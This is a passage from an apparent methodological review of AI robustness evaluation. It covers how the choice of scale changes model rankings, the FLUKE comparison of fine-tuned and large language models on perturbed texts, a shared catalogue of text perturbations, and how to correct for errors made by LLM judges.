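| Chen, Jin and colleagues | commercial services | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Romanou and colleagues | large language models | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Kelly and colleagues | large language models | yes | partly | – | yes | yes |
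| Xu and colleagues | agents | yes | partly | – | yes | yes |
| Otmakhova and colleagues | small and large language models | yes | partly | – | yes | partly |

Where the changes were only partly equal, the researchers had used some of the tested systems, or close relatives of them, to choose or write the test items. For example, they selected photographs for ImageNet-A based on ResNet-50's errors. RobustBench and Simonetto and colleagues ran the same attack on every network, but the same attack can work better against one design than another. In the transfer experiment, the size of the changes varied about tenfold between models.

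Only four rows of the table compare different classes of model, and each uses only one type of data. None of the studies tests an image classifier, a hospital risk score and a chatbot on the same task, so none can rank all three.

Even a test that meets all five requirements may not settle how far apart two systems are. *SCORE* (2025) compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same multiple-choice questions and reported that the larger model led by 1 point or by 12, depending on the order of the answer options.

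### How the scale can decide the ranking

Suppose system A's accuracy falls from 98% to 94%, and system B's falls from 70% to 65%. Which system is more robust depends on how the loss is expressed.

| Measure | System A | System B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 4 points | 5 points | A |
| Share of right answers lost | 4.1% | 7.1% | A |
| Errors per 100 inputs | from 2 to 6, three times as many | from 30 to 35, a sixth more | B |
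| Odds of a right answer | from 49 to 15.7 | from 2.33 to 1.86 | B |
| Logit of accuracy | from 3.89 to 2.75, a fall of 1.14 | from 0.85 to 0.62, a fall of 0.23 | B |

The drop in accuracy shows how many more inputs will go wrong. On 1,000 inputs, system A makes 40 extra errors and system B makes 50. The ratio of new errors to old matters more to someone who has planned around the old error rate. A team with enough staff to correct 20 errors in every 1,000 documents would struggle if that number tripled to 60. But the ratio can make a trivial change look serious, since a fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99.7% also triples the errors.

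The share of right answers that a system loses shows how much of its usefulness remains. Xu and colleagues chose this measure because weak models have fewer right answers to lose and can otherwise appear robust. However, the ranking can reverse if the tester counts failures instead of successes, as it does for systems A and B.

The logit scale avoids this problem, because counting failures instead of successes only changes the sign of the result. It suits comparisons between systems with very different clean accuracy, so effective robustness uses it. However, a change in log-odds is hard to convert into money or staff time. Near 100% accuracy, one extra error in a small test can also change the result considerably.

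The agents' average scores show the same conflict in real data. They fell by a larger proportion on Toolathlon but by more points on APEX-Agents, where the drop on the logit scale was also larger (0.66 against 0.39).

When guessing already scores well, it makes sense to measure the loss in accuracy as a share of the accuracy above guessing. If systems A and B both choose between two equally common labels, guessing scores 50%. System A loses 4 of its 48 points above guessing, or a twelfth, and system B loses 5 of its 20, or a quarter.

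Another option is to compare only ranks, which do not depend on the scale. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) uses the change in a model's rank between clean and noisy pictures. This measure loses information about the size of the change. System A stays ahead of system B throughout, so neither rank changes, and a model already in first place cannot improve its rank. The result also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

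### Small and large language models on the same texts

Otmakhova and colleagues tested eight language models from two generations on the same altered texts. Each model did four tasks: finding names in a text, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, detecting contradictions in a dialogue, and labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Three of the models, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, are small, with 110 to 220 million parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further) on examples of each task. The other five were large language models, which received only written instructions.

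The researchers used 17 kinds of change and kept each one as small as possible. Some damage the text, such as misspelling a word. Most keep it fluent, such as making a sentence passive, using casual English or replacing names with names from regions that are probably rare in training data. GPT-4o wrote the altered texts and crowd workers checked them, which left about 100 texts for each kind of change in each task. Adding "not" to a sentence may change the right answer, so the workers also labelled the altered texts without seeing the original labels.

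For each text, let o be 1 if the model is right on the original and 0 if it is wrong, and let m be the same for the altered version. The score is

U = 100 × the average of |m − o|.

U is the percentage of texts on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Unlike the flip rate, it doesn't count a change from one wrong answer to another, and it doesn't penalise a model for changing its answer when the right answer has changed too.

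The table gives the average U over all 17 kinds of change. Lower is better.

| Model | Type | Names | Pronouns | Contradictions | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | fine-tuned | 7.4 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-2 | fine-tuned | 8.6 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| T5 | fine-tuned | 8.3 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | large | 7.5 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | large | 6.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | large | 6.4 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
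| GPT-5 | large, reasoning | 9.3 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | large, reasoning | 13.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 |

On average, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 were more robust than the fine-tuned models on every task, but only by about one or two points. Individually, Claude 3.5 did worse than all three fine-tuned models on the reviews, and GPT-4o did no better than BERT on pronouns.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the newest models, reason at length before answering. They were the most robust group on pronouns and reviews, about as robust as the fine-tuned models on contradictions, and less robust than every fine-tuned model on names.

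The result for names is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at temperature 1, which makes answers vary from run to run, while the other large models ran at temperature 0. Some of the changes would therefore have occurred on unaltered text. The names task also gives partial credit for finding some of the names, so U picks up small fluctuations in a long answer. DeepSeek R1's score on this task never fell below 8, even for changes that barely affected Llama 3.1, which is what one would expect from random variation. On the reviews, where the answer is a single label, both reasoning models had a U of zero for several kinds of change. (The fine-tuned models' results for casual style on the names task are identical to those for text length, which looks like a copying error. Correcting it would probably move their averages by less than a point.)

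Averages also hide a clear improvement on sentence structure. When the researchers put sentences in the pronoun task into the passive, U was between 35 and 41 for the fine-tuned models and 9.5 for GPT-5. Negation remained difficult for both generations, affecting 21% to 31% of the texts in that task, and DeepSeek R1 did worst.

Not all of these results show brittleness in the strict sense. About half the negated texts in the pronoun task had a new correct answer, so they test whether a model follows the change in meaning. Unfamiliar names produced the highest scores on the names task, from 22 to 29, but most of the changes were improvements.

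U also depends on clean accuracy. If a model's errors fell at random, U would be about 9.5 at 95% accuracy and 32 at 80%. The comparison is still the most direct one between these two kinds of model, but it compares complete systems with different training and settings, so it can't show that size or reasoning alone caused a difference. Within the Llama 3.1 family, where design and training are more alike, U on school mathematics problems fell from 10.8 for the smallest version to 4.2 for the middle one, then rose to 5.5 for the largest.

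### Why separate studies rarely line up

FLUKE and Brittlebench seem to conflict on which changes do the most harm. In FLUKE, Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent changes generally affect models more than damaged text does, but in Brittlebench, damaged words harmed every model more than paraphrases did.

Both findings could be right. FLUKE's spelling test alters a letter or two, whereas Brittlebench puts typos in far more of the words. U is the sum of gains and losses, while a drop in accuracy is losses minus gains. The tasks matter too, since sentence structure is more important for deciding whom a pronoun refers to than for answering a science question.

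One obstacle to comparison is that research teams usually write their own code for altering text, so "typos" in one study may not be the same edit as "typos" in another. In October 2026 Tran proposed a remedy, a software package called perturber with a catalogue of 68 standard perturbations in 11 families, such as changes to words, layout and the start or end of a prompt. The catalogue still includes several kinds of typo. One introduces character errors into words, another imitates keyboard slips and common misspellings, and a third uses a language model to write the mistakes.

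If a team publishes a perturbation's name, settings and seed (a number that fixes the random choices), others can recreate exactly the same altered text. Tran ran each rule-based edit 20 times, across five seeds, and the output was always reproducible. The software can also run ten of Brittlebench's edits using the original code. A researcher could apply those edits to FLUKE's texts to find out whether the edits or the tasks explain the disagreement.

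This works less well for the 16 edits that depend on a language model, including paraphrases, because the model may write something different each time. To compare results on those edits, teams would have to share the rewritten texts.

Standard definitions also can't make two tests equally difficult. One typo can do more harm in a six-word question than in a long one, and studies that use identical edits may still differ in tasks, scoring rules, model versions and number of runs. The catalogue covers only text and some structured data formats, and it offers no way to convert a typo rate into an equivalent change in a photograph or a hospital's patients. Developers could also train on the published edits, which might improve scores without making their systems more robust to other changes, as happened with corrupted images.

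Even with a shared catalogue, researchers must still choose which perturbations to use. In *SALMAN*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that swapping words often fools small language models, but large ones often cope with such changes, so researchers test them with more elaborate prompts. The paper proposes a single measure for both, which divides the distance between two inputs' representations in the model's last layer by the distance in its first. A very high ratio means that the model represents similar inputs very differently, and a very low one means that it represents different inputs as nearly the same. The measure requires access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used in a query-only audit of a commercial service.

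### Correcting for a judge's errors

Researchers can score a classifier against an answer key, but they often use another language model to judge a chatbot's free-text replies. The judge's errors then affect the chatbot's measured failure rate but not the classifier's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues explain how to correct for these errors in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

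Let θ be the true accuracy, f the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and m the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The judge then reports an accuracy of

p = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f.

Solving for the true accuracy gives

θ = (p − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the example used by Lee and colleagues, the judge marks 30% of wrong answers as correct (f) and 10% of correct answers as wrong (m). Suppose a chatbot's true accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when a tester rewords the questions. The judge's scores give an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% before the change and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% after it, so the drop appears to be 12 points instead of 20. If the accuracy of a classifier scored against an answer key falls by 15 points on the same task, the chatbot will wrongly seem more robust than the classifier.

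The correction recovers the true values: (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 90% and (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 70%. The judge's errors shrink every difference in accuracy to 60% of its true size, which is why the correction divides by 0.60. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it.

Testers have to estimate the two error rates from answers that people have checked. If people check 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points, even with unlimited test questions. The corrected drop of 20 points is more precise, with a margin of about 4 points, because the same error rates apply before and after the change.

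Accurate judges distort the results much less. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. The divisor is therefore 0.871 + 0.968 − 1 = 0.839, and a reported rate of 50% is corrected to (0.50 − 0.032) / 0.839, or about 56%.

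The correction works only if the judge does better than guessing, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. Otherwise the divisor is zero. The correction also can't make up for a judge that misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a working transaction-handling system that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. A failure rate of zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

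A check of a judge's work should therefore look for both right answers that the judge rejected and wrong answers that it accepted. The second review by Kelly and colleagues could find only the first kind of error.

### When the judge is less accurate on one system

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on half of their inputs and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge detects 90% of one system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable replies, the reported failure rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. If the figures for the other system are 76% and 16%, its reported rate is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) both point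 out that the measured success rates of attacks on chatbot safeguards also depend on the number of attempts and on the judge.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but two language models acting as judges put it about 12 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models increased the estimated deficits to 33 and 22 points. This happened because one judge's divisor was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing, but 0.38 for Qwen's. The other judge showed a similar imbalance.

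Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left a margin of error too wide to be useful. A method that starts from each model's accuracy on the answers people have checked, and uses the judge only to refine that figure, worked better. It correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 13 to 15 points. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and drawing weaker conclusions when those rates are high or differ between models.

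In robustness tests, a perturbation may affect the judge as well as the system under test. If the judge is given the perturbed question, its error rates may differ between the clean and perturbed conditions, and that difference would then account for some of the apparent drop in performance. A careful comparison of two chatbots would therefore need four sets of human-checked answers, one for each chatbot in each condition. With 200 answers in each set, people would have to check 800.
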